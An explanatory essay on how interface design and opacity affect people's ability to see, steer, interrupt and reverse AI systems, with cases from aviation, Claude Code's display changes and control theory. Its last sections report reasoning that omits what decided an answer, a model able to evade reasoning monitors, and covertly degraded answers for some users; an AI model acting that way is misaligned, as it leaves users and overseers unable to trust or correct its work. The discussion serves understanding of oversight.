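# How interface design affects people's control of AI systems, and why opaque systems resist it

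## What a person needs in order to control a system

Controlling an AI system means getting it to do what one wants and correcting it when it does something else. *Controllability* is how well a given person can do this with a given system. The *interface* is everything people use to see what the system does and to act on it, including displays, typed prompts, settings and stop buttons. Two products that run the same software can differ greatly in controllability because one shows a change before it takes effect and the other shows it afterwards or never. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, developed much of the vocabulary for this in the 1980s while working on text editors and industrial displays.

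A *model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. A *chatbot* lets a person type or speak to a model and read its answer. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages, and it may take many steps between one instruction and the next. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer before using it, but an agent's mistake may have changed a file before anyone notices.

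### The control loop and its two gulfs

In engineering, controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, adopts this definition. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way. A person using a computer must first form a goal, since nobody has set one for them, and express it in a form the system accepts. They then see what the system does, compare that with the goal, and make corrections, usually by expressing the goal in a new way, which starts the loop again.

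Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, divided the loop into seven stages: establishing the goal, forming an intention, specifying a sequence of actions, executing it, perceiving the state of the system, interpreting that state, and evaluating it against the goal. He offered the stages as an approximation. People skip some and repeat others. Someone monitoring a running process often starts in the middle, when an alarm goes off, and forms a goal only after working out what is wrong. People who supervise AI agents are often in the same position.

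The loop can break in two places, which Norman called gulfs. The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants and what they can do. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what they see and what has happened, including whether it is what they wanted. Both exist because people think about their goals in different terms from the ones machines work in. Norman's example was a bath with two taps. The bather cares about total flow and temperature, but the taps control only the rates of hot and cold water. Total flow is the sum of those rates, and temperature depends on their ratio, so making the water hotter at the same flow means turning both taps at once. A single-lever mixer removes most of the difficulty by using one direction of movement for flow and another for temperature.

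Norman's refrigerator had two compartments and two dials, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", but each dial affected both compartments. The instruction plate told the owner to allow 24 hours after any change for the temperature to settle. By then the owner has probably forgotten what they changed, so they can't learn from the result. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had one cooling unit and one thermostat, and that one dial set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. An owner who knew how the dials worked could have used them, but without that knowledge they gave hardly any control. This is a reason not to judge an interface by its number of settings.

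A designer can close a gulf without changing the underlying machine. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) described an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. The meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate in their head. A second display shows the rate directly, so the operator no longer has to calculate it. They also warned that practice can hide a gulf. An expert in an old text editor told them that he simply thought "delete that word" and his fingers typed the command. He had learned to translate the thought into the command without noticing, but the two were still just as different, and a newcomer would still have to learn the translation.

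### One photograph, edited twice

Suppose a parent has a picture of their daughter on a beach and wants to remove the stranger standing at the left edge.

With a brush tool, the parent picks the eraser, sets its width and carefully paints over the stranger. Each stroke appears on the picture immediately, so the parent sees that the brush has missed a foot and paints over it as well. The software then fills the gap with invented sand and sea. The parent compares the result with the goal, notices that the stranger's shadow is still on the sand, and paints over that too. If the new patch bends the horizon, they undo the last stroke and make a smaller one. The parent doesn't decide how the software fills the gap, but they choose where it does, so they know where to check the result.

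The second time, the parent types "remove the man on the left". This is much less work, and the gulf of execution has nearly closed. But the request doesn't specify whether the man's shadow and towel should go too, or whether the software may change anything else. Using the brush would have settled these questions. When the new picture comes back without the man, the parent has to check all of it, including the daughter's face, because nothing in the request confined the edit to one area. If they write another sentence to correct the shadow, the next version may fix it but alter the daughter's hair. Typing the request has moved effort from execution to evaluation, where people skimp more easily because a picture with an unnoticed change looks finished.

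Hutchins and colleagues called the two designs *model-world* and *conversation* interfaces. In a model-world interface, the user acts on a representation of the thing itself. In a conversation interface, the user describes what they want to an intermediary. Hutchins and colleagues did not think that acting was always better than describing. Giving one instruction to remove the same timestamp from two hundred photographs is easier than brushing it out of each one. Using a brush also takes manual precision, which software can sometimes supply. Johnson and Roberts observed in *Direct manipulation* that brush-like interfaces encourage people to think of a system as a tool, while language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant or co-worker.

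Some products now let users either point to what they want changed or describe it. In Google Photos, a user can tap or circle part of an image and get suggestions for that area, such as erasing a distraction, or describe the edit by text or voice. One request that Google suggests, "Remove the reflection on the window", is specific enough to check. When Google (2025) extended the feature to more Android phones, it told users that they could also just ask the editor to "make it better". That request is easy to express mainly because it barely specifies a goal, so the user can judge the result only by whether they like it.

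Even when asking is easy, reviewing and correcting the results can be hard. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, heard from researchers and technologists who were tired of revising prompts. One said that after enough rounds of iterating and reviewing, it might be simpler to do the work directly. The interviews don't measure how common this complaint is, but they describe a loop in which making a request takes little effort and each correction takes nearly as much as starting over.

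### Two standards that define controllability

International standards use the word "controllability" in two senses. The older sense comes from interface design. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-110, 2020) lists controllability among seven principles for interactive systems. A system meets it when the user keeps control of the interface and the interaction, including its "speed and sequence" and its adaptation to the individual. The recommendations for this principle cover interruption by the user, flexibility and individualisation. For example, an online form follows the principle well if people can fill in the fields in any order, stop halfway and return the next day. The standard's scope excludes the specifics of AI features. ISO confirmed the 2020 text in 2025.

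The second sense comes from ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on automated AI systems, which defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". It sets two conditions. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. The specification also defines an *out of control state*, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions, for instance because a connection has failed. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it excludes a system that produces terrible results but still stops on command.

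ISO 9241-110 covers the course of an interaction, while TS 8200 covers whether anyone can change what the machine is doing. A system can satisfy one without satisfying the other. For example, an agent's window might let the user interrupt, rephrase and rearrange everything on display, but its stop button might halt only the text on the screen while the job keeps running on a server. The user then controls the interaction but can't intervene in the work. A plant controller that engineers can shut down with an obscure command allows intervention but gives them little control over the interaction.

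TS 8200 also does not guarantee human control. The controller may be an authorised person or "another external agent", so a system that accepts commands only from other software could meet the specification without any person controlling it.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several other good properties of AI systems often travel with control, and people easily mistake them for it.

*Transparency* means that people can see a system's workings or progress. An airline passenger with a seat-back map can follow the aircraft's position, speed and height but cannot influence any of them. Norman foresaw a similar situation for computer users. He wrote that too much automation turns the user into "a passive observer of operations", who no longer decides what the system does or how.

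People often control devices without *understanding* them. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that people who use elevators and cameras value the automation in them and still think of themselves as operating the device. Few could explain the order in which an elevator answers calls, but they can choose a floor, watch the number and get out. ISO/IEC note that controllability can matter most for AI systems whose underlying technique cannot offer full explainability. *Opacity*, which means that a given person cannot see or cannot understand a system's workings, therefore does not by itself prove that control has failed. An elevator is easy to control without understanding it, though, because it can do only a few things and its display shows the one that the passenger cares about.

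*Oversight* is watching a system's work with the power to approve, change or stop it. It is an activity, and control is an ability it requires; ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Someone who starts an agent and goes to lunch, leaving a working stop button on the screen, has control but is not exercising oversight. Watching a system without being able to control it is more dangerous, and is oversight in name only. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic flight-control system called MCAS that relied on a single sensor. The designers of MCAS believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it and the pilots had no training in how to override it, so they were formally in charge of the aircraft without the means to control it.

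A system can behave well without a person controlling it. An airbag inflates at the right moment, too fast for anyone to approve it, and Shneiderman counts this as a proper use of high automation with little human control, given careful design and extensive testing. (He treats automation and human control as separate quantities, so a system can have much of both.) More control is also not always better. A car that responds perfectly to a drunk driver is fully under control but dangerous, and Shneiderman cites ignition locks that test the driver's breath as a sensible limit on what a person can make a machine do.

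### Seeing, specifying, intervening and reversing

The loop and the two ISO definitions, taken together, come down to four abilities.

*Seeing* is finding out what the system is doing and has done, in terms that bear on the goal. Before accepting a coding agent's edit, programmers can read a *diff*, which shows the lines the edit would add and remove. Cohoon passes on usability specialist Jakob Nielsen's advice to show whatever representation best helps the user judge the output. That might be a plot for a data analysis, or quotations with links to the papers for a summary of recent research. A complete log of ten thousand steps can fall short, as the tank's meter did, because the user still has to extract the one fact they need.

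*Specifying* means telling the system what to do, and what to leave alone, in enough detail to rule out unwanted results. An interface can help by asking about the intended tone before a chatbot drafts a letter, or by offering sliders for choices that are hard to describe. Specifying continues after the first request, because people often work out what they want when they see a result that isn't right.

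*Intervening* is changing or stopping the work while it is under way. The most obvious example is a stop button, which works only if the system accepts and executes the instruction, ISO/IEC's second condition. The person also needs time to see the problem, decide and act before the damage is complete. An airbag deploys too quickly for anyone to do this, and an agent working at machine speed may also act too quickly.

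*Reversing* is restoring an earlier state. Undo does this in an editor, version control does it for code by keeping every earlier version, and some chatbots let a user return to an earlier message and continue differently from there. Reversing lets people repair mistakes and also makes it easier to experiment. ISO gives the example of a person preparing a presentation who applies a style, looks at it, undoes it and tries the next. It classes this use of undo under controllability, and the use of undo to fix an error under a different principle.

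A strong ability can partly make up for a weak one. Shneiderman notes that when high-frequency trading programs set off crashes in financial markets, billions of dollars were lost in a few minutes, too quickly for much intervention, yet market managers with adequate logs of the trades could often repair the damage afterwards. Being able to see what had happened let them reverse it. Reversal is possible only where someone still holds the earlier state or has authority to restore it. A user can roll back a document that an agent has edited, but if the agent has also emailed it to a client, the user cannot undo the client's reading of it.

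## Why a hidden process is hard to control

When a system is opaque to people, they find it harder to see what it is doing, specify what they want, intervene, and reverse its actions. How much harder depends partly on the cause of the opacity, because better design can remove some causes but has little effect on others.

### Where opacity comes from

Suppose a bank's scoring program refuses someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. The bank may keep the scoring rule secret, or it may publish the rule as code that the applicant can't read. Or the program may have learned its rule from millions of past loans, and even the engineers who built it may be unable to say how it arrived at this score. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes these three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and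 the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

The same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for cases in which only the users can't see how a system works, and "deep opacity" for harder cases. A diner can't see why an app recommended a restaurant, for example, but the company that runs the app may be able to look it up. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A large model is opaque in practice to an expert who might be able to follow any one connection but could never get through all of them. A system whose program was partly formed during training may be opaque in principle, because nobody, including its developers, can tell which parts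 came from people's instructions and which from statistical patterns in the data.

An interface can help most when the obstacle is a lack of technical knowledge. A bank's website could tell a rejected loan applicant that a smaller loan would have been approved, and the applicant could act on that without reading any code. A designer can easily reveal what a company keeps secret, but only if the company agrees. An interface can't make billions of learned numbers readable, but it can show what went into the model, what came out, and what the system then did, which is all a person needs for many corrections.

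### The argument from opacity

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) claims that "without transparency, humans cannot control AI". Transparency here covers a system's design logic, data sources and operation. The paper's evidence is a case in which people were slow to spot a bias because developers had not adequately disclosed the system's training data or how it picked out features. A late correction doesn't show that correction was impossible, and people could have found the bias by checking the system's results without seeing its training data.

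A more careful version of the argument goes like this:

1. Steering a process means closing a gap between what is happening and what someone wants.
2. The person has to notice the gap while there is still time to close it.
3. The person has to know roughly what a correction will do.
4. An opaque process hides the gap and makes the effects of corrections unpredictable.
5. So corrections to an opaque process come too late or miss.

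The opening premise just restates the control loop. The need to notice in time is also hard to dispute, because someone who learns in March that an agent paid the wrong supplier in January can no longer stop the payment. Prediction is less necessary than it seems. A person adjusting a shower only has to know which way to turn the tap for warmer water, because they can feel the result and adjust it again. Prediction matters more when each attempt is slow, expensive or irreversible.

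The argument depends mainly on the claim that opacity hides the gap and disrupts the response. That claim does not distinguish between a person not seeing how a process works and not seeing what it has done. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, treats these separately.

### Two rooms and one thermometer

Control theory describes a system by its *state*, the numbers that describe its condition at a particular moment. An operator sets inputs and measures outputs. In Sarachik's textbook definition, a system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any starting state to any other state. A system is *observable* if an operator can work out its state from its outputs. Kalman introduced both ideas in 1960. "Controllable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use because it leaves out whether anyone can tell which input to choose.

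Take two rooms with a heater in room 1 and a fan that blows some of the warm air into room 2. None of it comes back. Let x1 and x2 be the temperatures of the rooms in degrees above outdoors, and u the heat added each hour. A prime marks the value an hour later:

x1' = 0.9·x1 + u

x2' = 0.1·x1 + 0.8·x2

Each hour, room 1 keeps nine-tenths of its warmth and gains u, while room 2 keeps eight-tenths of its warmth and gains a tenth of room 1's. The only thermometer is in room 1. With u = 2, room 1's temperature, x1, settles where x1 = 0.9·x1 + 2, which is 20. Room 2's temperature, x2, then settles where x2 = 0.8·x2 + 0.1·20, which is 10.

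Now someone opens a window in room 2, and the fraction of its warmth it keeps each hour falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The room's temperature drops from 10 to 8 in the first hour, then to 6.8, then to about 6.1, and eventually settles at 5. The thermometer in room 1 reads 20 the whole time, because nothing in room 2 affects room 1.

| Window in room 2 | Room 1 (measured) | Room 2 (unmeasured) | Eventual rise in room 2 from one more unit of heat |
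|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Open | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

The system is controllable whether the window is open or shut. Heat added to room 1 reaches room 2 an hour later, so some sequence of inputs can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures, provided the operator can heat and cool as much as required. But the system isn't observable. Readings from room 1 contain no information about room 2, however many the operator takes, so the operator can warm room 2 but can't tell whether it needs warming.

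From a complaint, the operator would learn that room 2 is too cold, but not how much more heat it needs. An operator who knows from experience that one more unit of heat adds 5 degrees there would turn the heater up by one, but with the window open the temperature would rise only 2.5 degrees. Keeping room 2 at 10 degrees with the window open takes u = 4, which heats room 1 to 40. An operator who could see into room 2 would shut the window instead.

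Knowing how the system works can partly replace measurement. An operator who knows both equations and the heater setting can calculate that room 2 is at 10 without going in, and engineers often use software to make such estimates. But after the window opens, the calculation still gives 10 and no reading contradicts it. Moving the thermometer to room 2 works better. The temperature there depends on both rooms, so a single thermometer there makes the system observable. When the window opens, the operator sees 8 instead of 10. Someone who still believed the old equations would wrongly conclude that room 1 had fallen to the outdoor temperature, since 8 = 0.1·x1 + 0.8·10 only if x1 is 0, but they would still go and check.

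The operator loses control of room 2 because they can't see its temperature. This happens even though the rooms are simple, and even if the operator understands the heating perfectly.

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a system whose state is the most recent stretch of text, up to a fixed length. The model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token pushes out the oldest. Once the model has written enough to fill the whole stretch, anyone who has read its output has seen the full state. A reader who also knows the opening text knows the state from the start. The paper proves that standard text models are observable in this sense. This no longer holds when the provider adds a hidden *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, because different hidden states can then produce the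 same visible words. A product also makes the model less observable if it hides some of the model's own text, for example by showing only a summary of its reasoning.

Secrecy can stop users from observing what a model's design would otherwise let them see. Letting them see it would still not make the model understandable. A user who can see every word usually can't work out why the model produced them or what it would have written if the request had been phrased differently.

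### Norman's case against blaming automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (written in 1989 and published by the Royal Society in 1990), Norman examined aircraft crews in much the same position as the heating operator. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right, so the plane flew steadily and the crew had as little sign of the engine trouble as the thermometer in room 1 gave of the open window. By the time the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

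Another crew was luckier. Their second officer was feeding all the engines from the number 2 fuel tank when he noticed the level in number 3 falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the plane started to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for an imbalance that had reached about 2,000 pounds.

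Norman blamed incidents like these on poor feedback, though many people at the time would have blamed too much automation. As evidence, he cited a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer had warned him that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied. When United Airlines had captains fake a subtle incapacitation during simulated landings, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

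Norman then imagined a captain who hands over the flying, first to an autopilot and then to a human first officer. Either way, the captain has automated the task, but the autopilot compensates silently, while the first officer would probably mention that he seems to be correcting more and more, and wonder why. Norman wanted equipment to provide similar feedback. He thought designers left this out partly because the equipment works without it, so the job looks finished. Adding an alarm to every instrument wouldn't solve the problem, because numerous unreliable alarms irritate people more than they inform them.

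This kind of autopilot moves the same controls the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turning during the fuel leak. But when Norman took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's movement even though he had read the accident report. A signal can therefore meet the mathematical definition of observability and still be useless to a busy person.

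Norman's evidence was a handful of incidents, and he had not yet run the experiment he planned on his two imagined flights. The silence on Cape Cod also shows that human colleagues don't always give good feedback. Norman admitted that any competent programmer could write a monitor for unusual steering corrections, but nobody knew how to build one that would notice the next, different problem and raise it tactfully. Still, he had identified a way to help the crew without their having to understand the autopilot any better. The captain can't see into the first officer's mind either, and relies on what the first officer does and says.

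### Drivers, managers and dog handlers

Most drivers couldn't explain how their car works. They see the result of each turn of the wheel at once, and the same turn has nearly the same effect every time. The engine is opaque to them, but they can tell how far they are from where they want to be and predict what a correction will do.

Driving is a good counterexample to the strong claim, but drivers also get help that users of AI may not. Engineers designed the controls so that a driver needs to know very little, and a mechanic who understands the engine can repair it. A large learned model may have no equivalent of the mechanic. Driving also depends on watching the road. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman warned that people who only supervise will grow complacent when the automation works for hours. Even a driver who understands the engine perfectly might then take over too late.

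In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) observes that humans are fundamentally opaque and that we trust them anyway. He writes mainly about military AI, and proposes that people treat opaque systems the way a handler treats a trained dog. The handler may not know why the dog does something, but knows the dog well enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Training also matters, since a Labrador trained for hunting will bolt after whatever its owner tells it to fetch, while one trained to guide a blind person will take care to keep that person out of danger. Wood doubts that software that explains an AI system's decisions will always increase trust, because users who catch it giving wrong explanations may trust the system less than if it had given none.

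Wood mostly defends trust, which can exist without control. A manager may trust an employee who is secretly stealing from the company. Managers have control because they can inspect the work, ask questions, hear from customers, and move someone off a project. If an employee hides bad results well enough, the manager is in the same position as the operator with a thermometer in the wrong room.

Familiarity can also mislead. Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen showed "Malfunction 54", which operators couldn't interpret. They were so used to frequent minor faults that they gave the dose again. Their experience with harmless faults didn't help them recognize a dangerous one. Wood concedes that familiarity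 doesn't translate directly into predictability and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

A weaker claim is consistent with these tests. People can steer a process without understanding it if they can see the results they care about in time to respond and know from experience roughly what their corrections will do. Opacity reduces their control when either condition fails and they have no understanding to fall back on. I expect this mostly where results are slow or out of sight, conditions are new, or someone has changed the process without telling them.

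Researchers can test from outside whether a particular AI system meets the conditions for control. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's dialogue with a model as a control process and estimates the model's *controllable set*, roughly the range of outputs that a user's inputs can bring about. The method assumes only that the model's outputs stay within bounds, and it gives a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate's error for a given number of samples. In tests on text and image generation, the paper found controllability "surprisingly fragile" and highly dependent on the setting. A user who has learned how a model responds in one task may therefore not be able to rely on the same response in the next.

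### When corrections miss

*You should not control what you do not understand*, a short 2019 workshop paper by Barbosa and Barbosa, argues that "control without understanding is dangerous". People often learn software by trying things out, which is safe in a tutorial or when they can undo the result. The paper argues that AI models are too unpredictable or too complex for this to work well. Users also don't know what data a model learned from, so they can't tell when they have moved beyond what it handles reliably. Developers who add controls to please users who distrust a model should therefore explain the model first.

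The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. It is most convincing for settings whose effects are delayed or permanent, like the dials on Norman's refrigerator, where the user has to wait 24 hours to see the result. It is much less convincing for a slider in a photo editor, where a person can see the change and undo it. Barbosa and Barbosa do distinguish control over a model's outcomes from control over the model itself, and say the latter requires better explanations. But withholding a control doesn't remove the danger, because the developer's settings stay in force and a user who sees that they are wrong can't change them.

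Hattab describes a *double uncertainty*. The model's output is uncertain because its data are noisy or because its training covered too few similar cases. The user is uncertain about what the model is doing, why, and what will happen if they intervene. Many common explanation tools don't help with that last question. They score how much each piece of information counted towards a result, so a doctor might see that a diagnostic model gave great weight to fever. The score reflects a learned association. It doesn't show whether the fever caused the illness or something else caused both, so it is a poor guide to what treating the fever would do.

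Hattab proposes building systems in three layers. The innermost would model causes and track its uncertainty. The next would translate the model's output into statements a person can act on, such as a warning that the case is unlike anything in the data. The outermost, the interface, would let the user override a decision, tell the system to ignore a feature, or rerun the analysis under another hypothesis. Hattab would judge the design by whether the person and the system together reach the goal safely, and regards trust as a poor measure. Nobody has tested the full framework. It depends on causal methods that Hattab says need further development, and on data that ordinary training sets usually lack.

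A correction can also fail because the system never receives it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) presents a model of this called DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems). In DECAI, the AI acts like the thermostat in a heated house, and the user is like the room. The interface is both the heater and the thermometer, since it presents the AI's output to the user and records the user's response. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that they want to model a collaboration, not a machine controlling a person.

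They write the loop as O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t)). The next output, O(t+1), depends on the current output, O(t), and on I(t), the user's response as the interface recorded it. The number α sets how much that response counts. A user's correction can therefore get lost if the interface records it badly or the system gives it little weight.

Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a young person who comes across a harmful video in a feed of short videos, recognises it as harmful and wants no more like it. As they described TikTok, the "not interested" button was hidden behind the share menu or a long press on the screen. The viewer doesn't find the button and keeps watching, the system counts the watch time as interest, and similar videos follow. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test. If they are right, the viewer immediately sees that the feed isn't what they want and knows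 what correction to make, but the interface has no good way to register that correction. Putting the button on the main screen would help even if the recommendation algorithm stayed as opaque as before.

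## What AI products show of their work

A person who has given an agent a job may go an hour seeing only the parts of its work that the product's designers chose to show. Designers can show the actions the agent has taken, its plan for the rest of the job, and its reasoning. Each helps the user correct different mistakes.

### Actions, plans and reasoning

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that sometimes makes an online shop refund customers twice. A record of the agent's *actions* lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and the lines it changed. The programmer can check this record against the files, interrupt when the agent opens the wrong one, and work out later what to undo. But the record doesn't show why the agent took those actions. An agent that opens the invoicing code may have misunderstood the problem or be ruling out a possible cause.

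A *plan* describes what the agent will do next. For example, it might be to find the code that issues refunds, add a check for earlier refunds, and run the tests. Correcting a plan takes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a planning mode, which a February 2026 release improved for people who use the agent inside a code editor (Anthropic, 2026). The displayed plan now updates as the agent revises it, and users can comment once it is ready for review. The release also fixed a fault that had made Claude Code leave planning mode and start making changes after it condensed a long conversation. A user still looking at the plan would have had to check the record of actions to find out that the work had begun.

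*Displayed reasoning* is the text, full or summarised, that a product shows as the model's thinking. It can reveal a misunderstanding that the plan leaves out. For example, the programmer might read that the agent treats any second refund on an order as a mistake, when the shop often refunds two items separately. One more sentence of instruction would fix that. But reasoning is harder to check than actions or plans. The programmer can compare the actions with the files, and the plan with later actions, but can compare the reasoning only with the agent's behaviour.

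### The missing file names

Claude Code used to name the files it was reading. In version 2.1.20, released on January 27, 2026, Anthropic replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". The release notes mention that these lines now change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finishes, but not that the file names were removed.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the change in February, posting as bcherny on the programmers' forum Hacker News. When Anthropic first released the product, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes or hours and used many more tools. Users had complained that the output overwhelmed them. Claude Code runs in the terminal, a text window with a single font size and little room. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before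 the release, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it.

The programmers who objected wanted to see file names mainly so that they could interrupt the agent. One said he had often seen which files Claude was reading, stopped it and supplied missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another, a chief technology officer, explained that files with "payment" in their names can belong to different parts of a large business, and that the agent easily starts in the wrong part when he writes a request too quickly. He needed the names for only about three seconds, to check the first few files it opened before he turned to another task. File names also help with security, because they would show that an agent had opened a file of passwords. A retired engineer in the discussion wanted to monitor access to critical directories.

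Cherny expected people to need less detail by default as agents make fewer mistakes. But agents also run for longer, so one that starts in the wrong part of the code can now waste an hour there. Better agents therefore make it more important to show people the first file, even though they reduce the need to show the four-hundredth.

One user asked what useful information a line such as "Read 4 files" gave anyone, and suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner. Cherny answered that the display was a balance, and that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything. Another user then asked what he was supposed to do with the number of files, and whether he could ever use it to tell if the model was on the right track. Like a spinner, the count shows that the agent is busy.

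Anthropic first responded by changing *verbose mode*, an existing setting that had shown far more than file names. It now restored the names, and a keyboard shortcut showed the rest. Many users still refused the setting because they remembered how much text it used to show, and Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed it. The amount of text mattered more to a blind programmer who replied to Cherny than to sighted users, because a screen reader speaks every line in order and its user can't skim past what is irrelevant. He said he had to choose between no information and all of it, and that the file names had been the usable level in between.

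In version 2.1.45, on February 17, Anthropic started showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is working on it. This gives someone who is watching the information they need to interrupt. It is less useful to someone who returns after the agent has finished and needs the names to work out what went wrong, because they disappear when the line collapses, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a third-party patch that restores them.

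### Changes behind the display

In early April, Cherny wrote that Claude Code now also hid the model's thinking because most people didn't look at it. He said this changed only the interface, not how the model reasoned, and that responses came sooner because the product no longer had to summarize the thinking. Anthropic kept a setting that restores the summaries in interactive sessions.

Some users had relied on the reasoning text. One had often read that the model needed to look something up, then interrupted when it didn't. Another rarely interrupted, but when Claude went off track he read the reasoning to find out why, then rolled back and tried again with a better instruction. People like him may seldom read the text but need it badly when something goes wrong, so a low rate of reading doesn't show that the text has little value.

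Other changes that spring affected the work itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced a month of complaints to three such changes. On March 4 the company had lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which sets how long the model thinks about a task, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Medium effort was much faster and, in the company's tests, only slightly less capable. A dialog in the product explained the change.

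Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible selector for the effort level, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. One user who replied to Cherny said they hadn't known about the change until the quality of the work collapsed, and estimated that repairs took about a day.

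Most people left the setting alone, perhaps because they preferred the faster answers or because they didn't connect a word in a menu with the faults in their code. A user who sees "medium" on the screen sees only the medium-effort answer, and can't tell how much better a higher-effort one would have been. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes users who assumed that the drop in quality was their own fault. It calls the changes silent, which fits the second change but is too strong for the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced.

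On March 26 Anthropic tried to save users money by discarding Claude's older thinking when they resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software discard thinking at every turn for the rest of the session, instead of just once. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Users could see these symptoms, but no display showed that the model had lost its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find the cause, partly because a separate change to how the product displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They fixed it on April 10.

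The third change, on April 16, added a system prompt instruction that limited the model's text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Shortening the model's output seems to have made its work worse, a risk that hiding the same text from the user would have avoided.

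In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately hid limits on what its new model would do for AI researchers and developers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they accused the company of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. He objected to a model that could silently corrupt its answers on subjects such as AI chip design. Anthropic withdrew the policy. The limits would have affected few people, but those people could have spent days rewording a request without knowing that rewording couldn't help.

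### Why displayed reasoning can mislead

An AI model computes its answers numerically, and its written reasoning includes only some of what influences the result. Many products show users a summary of that reasoning instead of the original text. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. It first checked that the models had used the hints, then counted how often their reasoning mentioned them. According to a user in the April discussion with Cherny, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and a planted hint is an artificial case, but similar things happen in ordinary work. If an accountant asks whether an expense is deductible, and the file contains a colleague's note saying "probably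 yes", the model might follow the note but display an argument based entirely on tax rules. The accountant could check every step of that argument without learning that the answer came from the note.

Written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer and still affect the model's work. When the March bug deleted Claude's earlier thinking, the model performed worse, so its later steps must have depended on that text.

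Programmers in the April discussion disagreed about how useful it is to read a model's displayed reasoning. One had seen Claude write confusing nonsense in its thinking and then do the right thing, so interrupting would have been a mistake. Another often noticed, while reading the reasoning, that he had left an instruction out of his request. Adding it helped whether or not the text reflected how the model reached its answer. Displayed reasoning is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A user who sees a wrong assumption can correct it, but even when the reasoning looks sound, the answer may rest on something the reasoning leaves out.

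AI companies also run *monitors*, usually other software, that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. How well this works is called *monitorability*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety overview disclosed a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The finding that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that told it to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. So Astra may behave better, but its reasoning is less useful for confirming this.

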